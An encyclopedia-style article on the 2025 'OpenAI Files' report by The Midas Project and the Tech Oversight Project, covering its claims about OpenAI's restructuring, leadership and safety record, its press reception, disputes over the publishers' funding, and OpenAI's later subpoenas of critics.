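# The OpenAI Files: reception and influence of The Midas Project's 2025 report on OpenAI

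## What the OpenAI Files were and what they said

*The OpenAI Files* (the Files) is a report on the governance, leadership and safety record of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it as a website on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had begun as a charity and was then trying to turn its business into a more ordinary company with no limit on investors' earnings. It completed a version of that change in October 2025. The groups gathered mostly public criticisms of OpenAI, sorted them under four headings and proposed reforms.

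### Authors, form and sources

The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded and run by Tyler Johnston, monitors leading AI companies and reports on how they handle transparency and safety. The Tech Oversight Project, led by Sacha Haworth, monitors large technology companies more generally. Johnston spent about a year collecting public information about OpenAI's inner workings, and the last month of that time turning it into a report, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025).

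The OpenAI Files is an interactive site of more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words. Its charts show OpenAI's original structure and the one it was proposing. They also show what The Verge calls the groups' "best guess" at the company's current structure and at the private investments of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the launch, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), puts the number of sources at over 200 and mentions testimonies from dozens of former employees. Less of this evidence was new than those figures can suggest. The sources were corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports, and The Verge noted that it and other outlets had already covered much of the material as individual stories. Nolan (2025) made the same observation in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report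 sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, an article for Fortune. The employees' words on the home page come from newspapers, magazines and a social media post rather than the groups' own interviews, although The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* listed "internal documents" among the contents.

The OpenAI Files is an archive that also makes an argument. Johnston described it to The Verge as "an archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions, but on its home page the groups wrote that OpenAI's promises of responsible development "have repeatedly crumbled under the weight of market forces", and they called the planned restructuring "the final unmasking" of the company. Readers who reject the argument can still check the quotations, which come with a date and the name of the outlet.

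The groups also expected questions about their funding. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, was suing OpenAI at the time. The groups wrote that they had "received no funding, editorial direction, assistance, or support of any kind" from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. They did not name their actual backers in the statement, and others still doubted their independence later.

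### OpenAI's structure up to June 2025

Most of the argument depends on legal arrangements that OpenAI built up over ten years. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Two months before the Files appeared, legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees sent an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), to the Attorneys General of California and Delaware. The letter relies on the wording of that purpose: "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission."

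A purpose of this kind has legal force because of fiduciary duty, the obligation of people who manage something for others to put those others' interests ahead of their own. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose. In the press release, Johnston called OpenAI's version "a fiduciary duty to humanity—a legal obligation to every reader of this report". This is loose as a statement of law, because members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose. In the United States, that is mainly the job of the state attorney general. But the idea of a duty to humanity explains why a watchdog group thought the public had a stake in how OpenAI arranged its shares.

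The nonprofit could not raise the money it needed, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with a profit cap, a limit on how much each investor could get back. OpenAI said at the time that it would negotiate the cap with each investor in advance, that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and that anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its cap was 100 times that amount, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University. It could therefore have collected $100 billion before the nonprofit received any excess. A cap that high would matter only if the company succeeded on an unprecedented scale. The groups were concerned with that case, and they described the cap as a way to send the proceeds to humanity if OpenAI built AI "capable of automating all human labor".

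By late 2024 investors wanted OpenAI to convert to a more traditional form, with shares and without caps. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round that, according to the Fletcher School, would turn into debt unless the company made that change. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would make its business a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The announcement, quoted in Not for Private Gain, said the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would take up charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

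After months of opposition, OpenAI gave up part of this plan in May 2025. Nolan reports that the business would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. The revised plan did not bring back the profit cap, an issue the Files address.

### The four areas of concern

The OpenAI Files claimed that OpenAI planned to lift the limit on investors' returns, that the nonprofit might lose real power even while it kept control in name, and that OpenAI was restructuring because investors had made their money conditional on it. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI itself, including two statements shown side by side on the home page. In March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had designed the capped-profit company to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it wrote that a public benefit corporation has to "balance shareholder interests, stakeholder interests,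 and a public benefit interest". The change from "ahead of" to "balance" sums up the argument, and it is strong evidence because readers can see it without having to trust a former employee or a journalist.

The later statement belongs to the plan that OpenAI had partly withdrawn in May, about six weeks before the Files came out. Its description of a PBC's duties still applied under the new plan, but it is not evidence of who would control the PBC. The groups had less evidence about control, and on the site they worded the point cautiously, writing that "the details suggest" the nonprofit's board would lack the authority to hold the company to its mission. They also granted that the nonprofit was keeping control "in some limited sense". In the press release, they warned more bluntly that the restructuring could transfer managerial control from the nonprofit's board to a for-profit corporation,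 and did not mention what OpenAI had promised in May. Their claim about investors is better supported, given the terms of the 2024 funding round.

**CEO integrity.** This is the most personal part of the Files. Its background is Altman's dismissal in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed him over his leadership and his communication with the board, then reinstated him within a week. The home page of the Files quotes two people who had worked closely with him. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had said, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had said that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Both quotations come from an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic of 15 May 2025, so two of the most damaging lines in the Files depend on one reporter's work. Separate support comes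 from a Washington Post article of December 2023, in which senior employees described Altman as psychologically abusive. The Post called their complaints a major factor in the board's decision to remove him.

The journalist Dmitriy Filonov lists further claims from this part of the report in his summary, also titled *The OpenAI Files*. One is that people tried to remove Altman at each of the three organisations he had led: his first startup, where senior staff twice went to the board, then the startup investor Y Combinator, then OpenAI. Another is that he misled OpenAI's directors, for example by telling them that the company's lawyers had approved an exemption from a safety process when they had not. The first claim simplifies what happened at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman and a mass revolt of employees, which Nolan mentions, helped to bring him back. The claim about the lawyers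 is narrower but more serious, because a board can't supervise safety if it gets false information about it.

**Transparency and safety.** The best-documented claim in the Files is probably that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares or share-like rights they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars. The groups cited a Vox article of 18 May 2024, whose reporter had seen the agreement. Altman replied at the time that OpenAI had not clawed back anyone's equity (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). His reply did not rebut the claim that the clause existed and could frighten people into silence. The groups also used the episode against Altman personally. He said he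 had not known of the threat, but according to Filonov's summary, he had signed documents that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out.

The evidence on safety itself relies more on testimony. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), wrote on Twitter in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He left for Anthropic, a competitor, which a sceptical reader may want to weigh, but he had been in a position to know. In June 2024 a group of insiders told The New York Times of a culture of recklessness and secrecy. The groups also accused OpenAI of cutting the time and resources for safety tests to meet release dates. Again, little of this was new to people who had followed the company. More than a year earlier, Meyer (2024) had written in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the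 mud* about OpenAI's failure to keep a promise of resources to a key safety team.

**Conflicts of interest.** Altman had said that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The groups answered that much of his wealth, which they put at $1.6 billion, was in companies that stood to gain from OpenAI's growth. The Verge names Retro Biosciences, Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI, each of which was a partner or supplier of OpenAI or had been involved in talks with it about a purchase. The groups raised the same doubt about other directors. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in OpenAI, which in the groups' view overlooked investments in its partners. They added that OpenAI had not announced that any director had recused themselves from the decision on the restructuring.

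Under a rule OpenAI published in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the for-profit partnership, and only directors without such a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The rule did not cover holdings in OpenAI's suppliers, so a director with a large one could still vote. The groups did not show that such a holding had swayed anyone's vote. Their press release uses the more modest phrase "potential conflicts of interest", and the picture of Altman's portfolio was a best guess.

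### What the groups asked for

The Files set out the groups' proposed reforms under three headings. "Responsible governance" meant structures that make OpenAI decide carefully, manage risks and keep its commitments. "Ethical leadership" meant holding its leaders to an unusually high standard, with scrutiny of their integrity and outside interests. "Shared benefits" meant binding commitments to spread the gains from AI widely.

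The groups' specific demands are easier to check against later events. In the press release, they called on OpenAI to keep its profit caps, put its mission first, and set up oversight strong enough to uphold its past commitments. According to Filonov, they also wanted the nonprofit to stay in control and Altman's conduct to be investigated again. The profit cap is the easiest demand to check, because OpenAI would either keep it or drop it, while a company can describe almost any arrangement as "robust oversight".

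The OpenAI Files addressed most of this to OpenAI. The company "could one day meet those standards", the report said in a passage that Nolan quotes, "but serious changes would need to be made". In the press release, Haworth also urged lawmakers and regulators to treat OpenAI as warily as they had learned to treat the other large technology companies.

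## How journalists, safety commentators and critics received it

Technology outlets covered the OpenAI Files within days of the launch, mostly sympathetically, and did not test most of the individual claims. Commentators on AI safety recommended the site as a reference work. Critics objected to the groups' choice of material and their sources of funding.

### Press coverage

Hayden Field, the senior AI reporter at The Verge, interviewed Johnston for an article on launch day. Johnston said part of the aim was to show how far OpenAI's conduct in 2025 had departed from its vision in the late 2010s. Field identified money as a prominent theme, especially how much OpenAI's executives and directors stood to gain from the company's success. Field carefully labeled the groups' guesses as guesses, but did not report checking any claim against its source.

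Two days later, Nolan's article for Fortune focused on Altman and safety, and gave readers more help in judging the material. She noted that much of it was old and that in May OpenAI had scrapped its plan for an independent for-profit company. She also traced some of the harshest remarks to Karen Hao's article in The Atlantic and to Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In the book, Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly senior at OpenAI, describe Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Nolan added that Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, so readers could take into account his interest in bad press for a competitor.

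TechCrunch took the groups' side more openly. Rebecca Bellan began *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI* by arguing that if AGI is only years away, humanity deserves a say in who builds it and how. She added complaints about training on other people's content without consent and about data centres straining the power supply, neither of which is among the groups' four areas of concern. She also seems to have made a small mistake by confusing two episodes. She wrote that senior employees tried to oust Altman in 2023 over "deceptive and chaotic behavior", but a list of findings that circulated among safety commentators applies those words to complaints at Loopt, Altman's first startup. NASCUS, an association of American credit-union regulators, later reposted the article with the passage unchanged.

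Smaller outlets covered the material in less depth. The Decoder wrote a few sentences about the launch and repeated the groups' stated goal of starting a public discussion. AI News' *‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI* attributed the site to "a growing chorus of critics". The Indian outlet Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) used a summary from ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, and told readers that it had asked the chatbot to "decode" the site for them.

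A reader of this coverage could count the same evidence more than once. Sutskever's remark about the "finger on the button" appeared in the Files, Fortune and TechCrunch, but all three relied on Hao's reporting. Nolan named Hao as the source, while Bellan wrote only that Sutskever "reportedly" said it.

### Safety commentators

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly newsletter on AI is widely read by people who worry about its dangers, wrote that people who had not followed OpenAI closely would learn a great deal from the site, and that those who had could send it to people who hadn't. He valued it more as a "compilation of horrible revelations" than for anything new. A few of the complaints about Altman were new even to him, he wrote, but they did not substantially change the overall picture.

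Elsewhere in the same issue, Mowshowitz accused Altman of lying. His hostility makes his opinion about the report's novelty more credible, because he had reason to play up any new evidence but played it down.

For the contents, Mowshowitz mostly reprinted a thread by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin called the site a "huge repository" and posted a list of findings that Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, had highlighted for him. According to the list:

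- Altman named himself as chairman of Y Combinator in securities filings for years, although he never held the post.
- He told Congress that he had no equity in OpenAI while he held indirect stakes through investment funds.
- OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a company in which Altman had invested.
- A hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, and OpenAI did not report the breach for over a year.

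Wiblin's list was quicker to read than the site but had a different emphasis. About three-quarters of its entries concern Altman personally, whereas the groups had put the restructuring first. Wiblin said he was skipping the restructuring because he had covered it before, but that in a way it was "really the bigger issue".

The list also mixed well-documented facts with weaker material. One entry repeated a rumour, labelled as such, that Altman might receive 7% of the restructured company, worth about $20 billion. But Altman reportedly took no equity in the new company under the October 2025 deal, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

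Other writers used the Files as a reference, as Mowshowitz had suggested. The journalist Garrison Lovely cited them in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* for the potential conflicts of interest of three OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, interviewed Johnston for a podcast episode, *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics*. The episode spends about seven minutes on the Files and almost 17 on the subpoenas that OpenAI later sent him, according to its chapter list.

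### The $100 trillion profit cap

Wiblin's list includes the claim that OpenAI quietly changed its profit cap to rise by 20% a year, and that at this rate the cap would exceed $100 trillion in 40 years. The rule was public before the Files appeared, as The Economist had reported in 2023 that the cap of 100 times an investment would rise by 20% a year from 2025. On the home page of *The OpenAI Files*, the groups mention only the original cap and OpenAI's plan to remove it.

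A sum that grows by 20% a year for 40 years becomes about 1,470 times as large (1.2^40), so the cap would have to start at about $68 billion or more to pass $100 trillion. Wiblin's entry has no starting figure. Two reasonable candidates are the $100 billion cap on Microsoft's first investment and the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion for the cap as a whole, which Mowshowitz cites in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

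| Starting cap | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (minimum for the claim) | $0.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $100 trillion |
| $100 billion (Microsoft's first investment) | $0.6 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $147 trillion |
| $272 billion (Levine's estimate) | $1.7 trillion | $10.4 trillion | $400 trillion |

So the figure is correct. On Levine's estimate, the cap would pass $100 trillion after about 32 years. That is roughly what the world economy produces in a year, so the cap would hardly limit anyone.

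But much of the effect comes from the choice of 40 years. The entry doesn't mention that over ten years the cap would grow about sixfold, which is a lot but does not sound absurd. It also omits OpenAI's ordinary commercial reason for letting the cap rise, which is that a fixed cap gets tighter the longer investors wait. A hundredfold return over 40 years is about 12% a year, which is not much for a risky startup. With the 20% rule, the same investor could have earned up to about 35% a year.

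The entry also criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing the change while continuing to take credit for capping profits. That criticism still stands despite The Economist's report, because a company that advertises a limit should mention that the limit grows. The rule had less than a year to operate before the restructuring abolished the caps.

### The charge of one-sidedness

The profit-cap entry is accurate but omits information a fair-minded reader would want. A critic could make a serious case that the same is true of the Files as a whole.

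The OpenAI Files says that "the companies leading the race to AGI" must meet exceptionally high standards, but it examines only OpenAI. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI also rush their safety tests or pressure departing staff into silence. OpenAI may be worse than its competitors, or its employees may just have talked the most to reporters.

The groups also gathered only adverse material. Every speaker under the home page heading "Voices from Inside OpenAI" is a critic. The section omits the employees who revolted in 2023 when the board dismissed Altman, although their revolt is relevant to whether staff trusted him. The revolt doesn't refute Murati or Sutskever, who had worked with him more closely than most, but readers who want to know what people inside OpenAI thought need to hear about both the revolt and the criticism.

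Johnston told The Verge that readers should draw their own conclusions, but Haworth took a harsher tone the same day. In the press release from The Tech Oversight Project, she accused Altman of self-dealing, or using a position of trust to enrich himself. She also said that he had "repeatedly lied" to the board and would not pay for product safety, and that this endangered people's lives. The findings in the same press release mention only "potential conflicts of interest", a much weaker charge.

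Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, had also campaigned against OpenAI before he published an archive about it. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects, he listed among the group's early work a petition he had co-led over OpenAI's "slow abandonment" of its original mission. He argued in the request that campaigns need a critical mass before companies "take the reputational threat seriously". He also warned that such work could polarise staff at AI companies and put them off safety concerns.

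The groups have a partial answer. They billed the Files as a collection of "documented concerns", so readers had no reason to expect a balanced portrait. They justified holding OpenAI to a high standard by citing the scope of its mission. This defense is convincing for the restructuring, because OpenAI was the leading developer that was trying to loosen a charity's control over its business, and a comparison with Google or Meta would have added little. It is less convincing for safety testing and the treatment of staff, where every large AI company faces similar choices.

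Outside the Files, The Midas Project also criticized other companies. Johnston's request describes a campaign to make an AI coding startup test its models for dangerous capabilities. The startup responded with an acceptable use policy, which was less than he had wanted. In May 2025, TechCrunch reported the group's finding that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety framework. This record is evidence against the idea that Johnston was working for OpenAI's competitors, but it does not provide the comparison between companies that the Files lack.

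### The publishers' donors

The most specific attack on the groups' independence came from periodjet, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. About four hours after a link titled *The OpenAI Files* was posted there, it had 21 points and only this comment. Periodjet wrote that both groups claimed to rely on individual donors but took most of their money from technology billionaires. The Midas Project supposedly depended almost entirely on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $150,000. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, supposedly supplied most of the other group's budget of $782,036. Periodjet added that the Tech Oversight Project's leaders had all worked for the Democratic Party.

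The comment gives no source for its claims, and those about the Tech Oversight Project remain unconfirmed. The claim about The Midas Project is partly wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Tallinn's grant to the group as $31,000. It also lists $10,000 in brackets, apparently an advance on the same grant, but even if it were additional, the total would be $41,000.

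Johnston's funding request suggests where the larger number came from. He wrote that the $31,000 was his biggest institutional grant so far, and that he was asking other donors for the remaining $119,000 he had requested from the fund. The two sums add up to $150,000. Periodjet seems to have mistaken the amount Johnston asked for, or a later total that happens to match it, for what Tallinn gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list The Midas Project among that year's recipients.

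Still, Tallinn's grant mattered to such a small organisation. Johnston was its only full-time employee at the time, and he estimated that it had about $50,000, counting money in the bank and pending grants. If that included the grant, more than half came from Tallinn. Johnston told potential supporters that his funding came mainly from individual donors and "(soon)" the fund, so he did not hide the connection. OpenAI suspected a link to Musk, but Futurism quotes Johnston as writing that the group had "never spoken with or taken funding from Musk and ilk".

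Mowshowitz was one of the people who advised Tallinn on the 2024 grants, but his panel recommended nothing for The Midas Project. The whole $31,000 came from a different panel, so he had not helped to fund the group he was praising.

Periodjet did not mention a more awkward fact, that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and so had a financial interest in one of OpenAI's main competitors. A grant from an investor does not contradict the groups' statement that they had taken no money from Anthropic or any other competitor. But the grant was for general support and came while Johnston was collecting material on OpenAI, so it probably paid for some of that work. There is no sign that Tallinn influenced the result, and the grant was less than 0.2% of the $19.86 million he was due to give away in that round of grants. Still, a one-sentence disclosure would have strengthened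 a report so concerned with other people's indirect interests.

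## How OpenAI responded

OpenAI said almost nothing about the Files. It declined to comment to The Verge on launch day, and its representatives did not answer Nolan two days later. It does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply since. On a page about its conflict with Musk, still on its website in November 2026, OpenAI accuses him of heading a "smear campaign" and does not mention the Files.

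OpenAI's lawyers had defended the restructuring in a letter to California's Attorney General about five weeks before the report's launch. Two months after the launch, OpenAI served Johnston and The Midas Project with subpoenas, or legal demands for documents.

### The letter to California's Attorney General

In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May with the 13-page *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The response predates the Files, so it can't be a reply to them, but the coalition had made several of the same criticisms.

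The lawyers were most specific about control. They wrote that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason, and that the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. These substantial powers count against the groups' suspicion that the nonprofit's board would lack the authority to hold the company to its mission.

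The lawyers confirmed what the groups later claimed about investors. The money OpenAI had recently raised was "conditioned on near-term structure changes", and many other investors had stayed away because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares. The lawyers argued that OpenAI needed the money. GPT-3 had taken over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, while Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI in 2025. The lawyers said that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI. This argument is serious, because a charity gains little from controlling a company that can't compete, but it only shows that OpenAI needed investors. Some of the terms those investors wanted could still have been bad for the mission.

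The lawyers described the profit cap as part of the 2019 structure and wrote that the nonprofit would exchange its existing interests for "a substantial equity stake" in the PBC. Those interests included the right to all profits above the cap. The lawyers did not defend removing the cap or say how large the nonprofit's stake would be.

They said less about the other subjects of the Files. They pointed out that after Altman's return in 2023 OpenAI had added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, and they claimed that OpenAI led the industry in safety. They did not discuss Altman's honesty, his investments or the agreements that had stopped former employees from criticising the company.

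### Objections to the letter

Garrison Lovely obtained the letter and criticised it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). He objected mainly to the change in the legal duties of the people who run the company. Under the existing operating agreement, the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, whereas directors of a PBC have to balance the two, as OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged. The nonprofit could dismiss directors, but that would not change their legal duties while they served.

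Others doubted that anyone would enforce the new duty. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that only shareholders can sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit, and that no PBC had ever been held to account in this way. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain told Lovely that the plan would move enforcement from the Attorneys General to "self interested shareholders". But the nonprofit would be one of those shareholders, and it could also dismiss the directors without going to court. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether the nonprofit's board would confront Altman. A former employee told Lovely that it would not, because Altman's loyalists held a large majority.

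The same former employee, who had signed the letter supporting Altman, disputed the lawyers' account of the 2023 employee revolt. The lawyers had called it an "outrageous claim" that money alone had motivated the staff. The former employee said that some staff had millions of dollars at stake in a sale of employees' shares then under way. They also said that many had signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse, even though they did not really trust Altman. If that is right, the Files' omission of the revolt matters less than it seems to, although one anonymous employee can't speak for hundreds of colleagues.

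Lovely thought the lawyers' remark about reluctant investors contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's 2024 funding round was oversubscribed, but a round can attract more money than the company seeks even if many investors decline. He had a stronger objection to the lawyers' complaint that the coalition had misdescribed the plan for the nonprofit, because the coalition had written in April, when OpenAI still intended to end the nonprofit's control.

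He also noticed that Musk's name came up nearly 20 times. The lawyers wrote that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying they worked with Musk. OpenAI was therefore linking its critics to Musk before the Files existed.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI could use the Musk lawsuit to investigate the suspected connection. It had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment and of making a "sham bid" for its assets. A federal judge ruled in August 2025 that he had to face them, according to NDTV's *Musk's lawyers ask US judge to block OpenAI*. During discovery, when each side gathers evidence, the parties can also demand documents from outsiders. OpenAI had subpoenaed Meta in June over its possible part in Musk's bid, according to *OpenAI lawyers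 question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*. In early August, it served subpoenas on Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025).

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations knocked at Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal papers on the evening of 19 August. Johnston was travelling in California and learned of the visit from his roommate. He then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one addressed to him and the other to The Midas Project.

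OpenAI asked about links to Musk and Meta, and also demanded the name of every donor to The Midas Project, with the date and amount of each gift. It wanted all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, and about possible investments in the company. Johnston wrote that this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring.

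Most of the evidence in the Files is public, but Field reports that the source material included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company. If Johnston had fully complied with the last demand, OpenAI could have learned who these people were and what they had told him.

In August, a judge who had let OpenAI gather evidence about Musk's plans to acquire it said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of what the company was seeking. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) probably covers the same decision, reporting that a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the bid and on Meta's involvement for the time being. Neither article mentions a ruling on Johnston's subpoenas, so the decision supports the complaint of overreach only indirectly.

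Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to produce everything. By October he had avoided handing over the full set of documents "for now", in Field's words. It is unclear what he did provide. Calvin said in Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that Encode refused to turn over any documents and heard nothing more. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that discovery had closed with most of the questions to Encode unanswered.

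The subpoenas still did some damage to The Midas Project, which had one employee. Johnston told Field that he tried to buy legal insurance afterwards and every insurer turned him down, with at least one explicitly citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said, and he called this another way of constraining speech. Insurers have an ordinary reason to avoid a client already involved in a lawsuit, so their refusals are little evidence of what OpenAI intended.

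Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, told Field she worried that the affair had produced "a story about the subpoenas" when the restructuring was what mattered.

### Kwon's explanation and the replies

Kwon defended the subpoenas on X in October, after Calvin had described his experience there. Mowshowitz reproduces both posts in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon argued that after Musk sued, several organisations had run campaigns backing his opposition to the restructuring, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He called subpoenas a routine step and said that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents on a subject, then negotiate over what the other side will produce.

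Johnston denied any link to Musk and said his group was 19 months old, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. That puts its founding in about March 2024, the year of the Musk lawsuit, so Kwon's dates are roughly right. But many people began to organise around AI in those years, so the timing is poor evidence that Musk funded the group. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He told Field that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year. According to Bell, the San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

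OpenAI's evidence of a link to competitors was sometimes very thin. It suspected one nonprofit, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the elderly owners had named the company after the street's former name.

In the same article, Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer who had also signed the May letter, argued more broadly that the public should know whether the critics' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors. This was a reasonable question for The Midas Project, since its donor Jaan Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, but the case was about Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the subpoenaed groups, argued that OpenAI was entitled to make well-founded,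 narrow requests about Musk's alleged harassment but had no general right to know who funds its critics. He also pointed out that The Midas Project, unlike Encode, had not filed a brief in the Musk lawsuit.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit because the links were so speculative. He was also concerned that a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers whether it searches its records or asks a court to cancel the subpoena, and thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the fees. He thought such demands might be appropriate between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. His objection is a better answer to Kwon's point about routine practice than the denials are, because a routine opening demand can still be ruinous for someone who can't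 afford to negotiate.

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be putting his career at risk by speaking up. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "out to get us", but said OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam was responding to Calvin's story and did not discuss the Files, but he called the dispute over departing employees' agreements OpenAI's "most significant crisis to date" and said the company had corrected the mistake. That remark supports one of the best-documented claims in the Files, though he was giving his personal view.

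### Whether OpenAI was reacting to the Files

The subpoenas could be read as retaliation for the Files. Two months after the Files were published, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, which had compiled them, and demanded its documents on the subject that the Files put first. Page also listed the Files among the campaigns that the subpoenaed groups had run, and Kwon's complaint about "campaigns" could easily include them.

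But at least seven nonprofits had reported subpoenas from OpenAI by 20 October, and most of them had no part in the Files. Encode, which had not worked on the Files, received its subpoena before Johnston did. The Tech Oversight Project, the larger of the Files' two publishers, had not reported one, which is hard to explain if OpenAI wanted to punish the publishers.

An open letter asking OpenAI for transparency about the restructuring may have been a more direct trigger for the subpoenas than the Files. The Midas Project helped organise the letter between the launch and 19 August. Encode also took part, and OpenAI's demands to Encode mention the letter by title. None of the requests to Johnston that Mowshowitz describes names the Files. Johnston connected the subpoenas with the open letter and the Attorneys General's approaching decision, and suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to bury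 his group in paperwork.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's defence makes this harder to believe, because he could have blamed the lawyers but stood by what they had done. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was pursuing opponents of the restructuring whom it already suspected of working with Musk. The Files may have helped make The Midas Project a target, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

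## Its use in the dispute over OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI's opponents rarely cited the Files while fighting the restructuring. The clearest citations are two footnotes by Not for Private Gain, the campaign behind the April 2025 open letter. It published both after the Attorneys General had let the deal go ahead. There is no known citation by the Attorneys General, by a legislator or in the Musk lawsuit. OpenAI accepted parts of what the two groups had asked for, but the Attorneys General were already pursuing similar terms before the Files existed.

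### Direct citations

The Attorneys General required most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but let the PBC's board decide who qualified. The Not for Private Gain campaign objected in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) that OpenAI counted some directors as independent despite their business relationships with the company. A footnote cites the Files' page on board conflicts for examples.

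The second footnote is in a report that Not for Private Gain (2026) published in September on OpenAI's compliance with the deal. It lists OpenAI's ten directors and identifies commercial ties for six. Two of the six, the heads of the bank BNY and the digital bank Nubank, had joined the board only that July, so the campaign documented their ties itself. For the other four, it referred readers to the Files.

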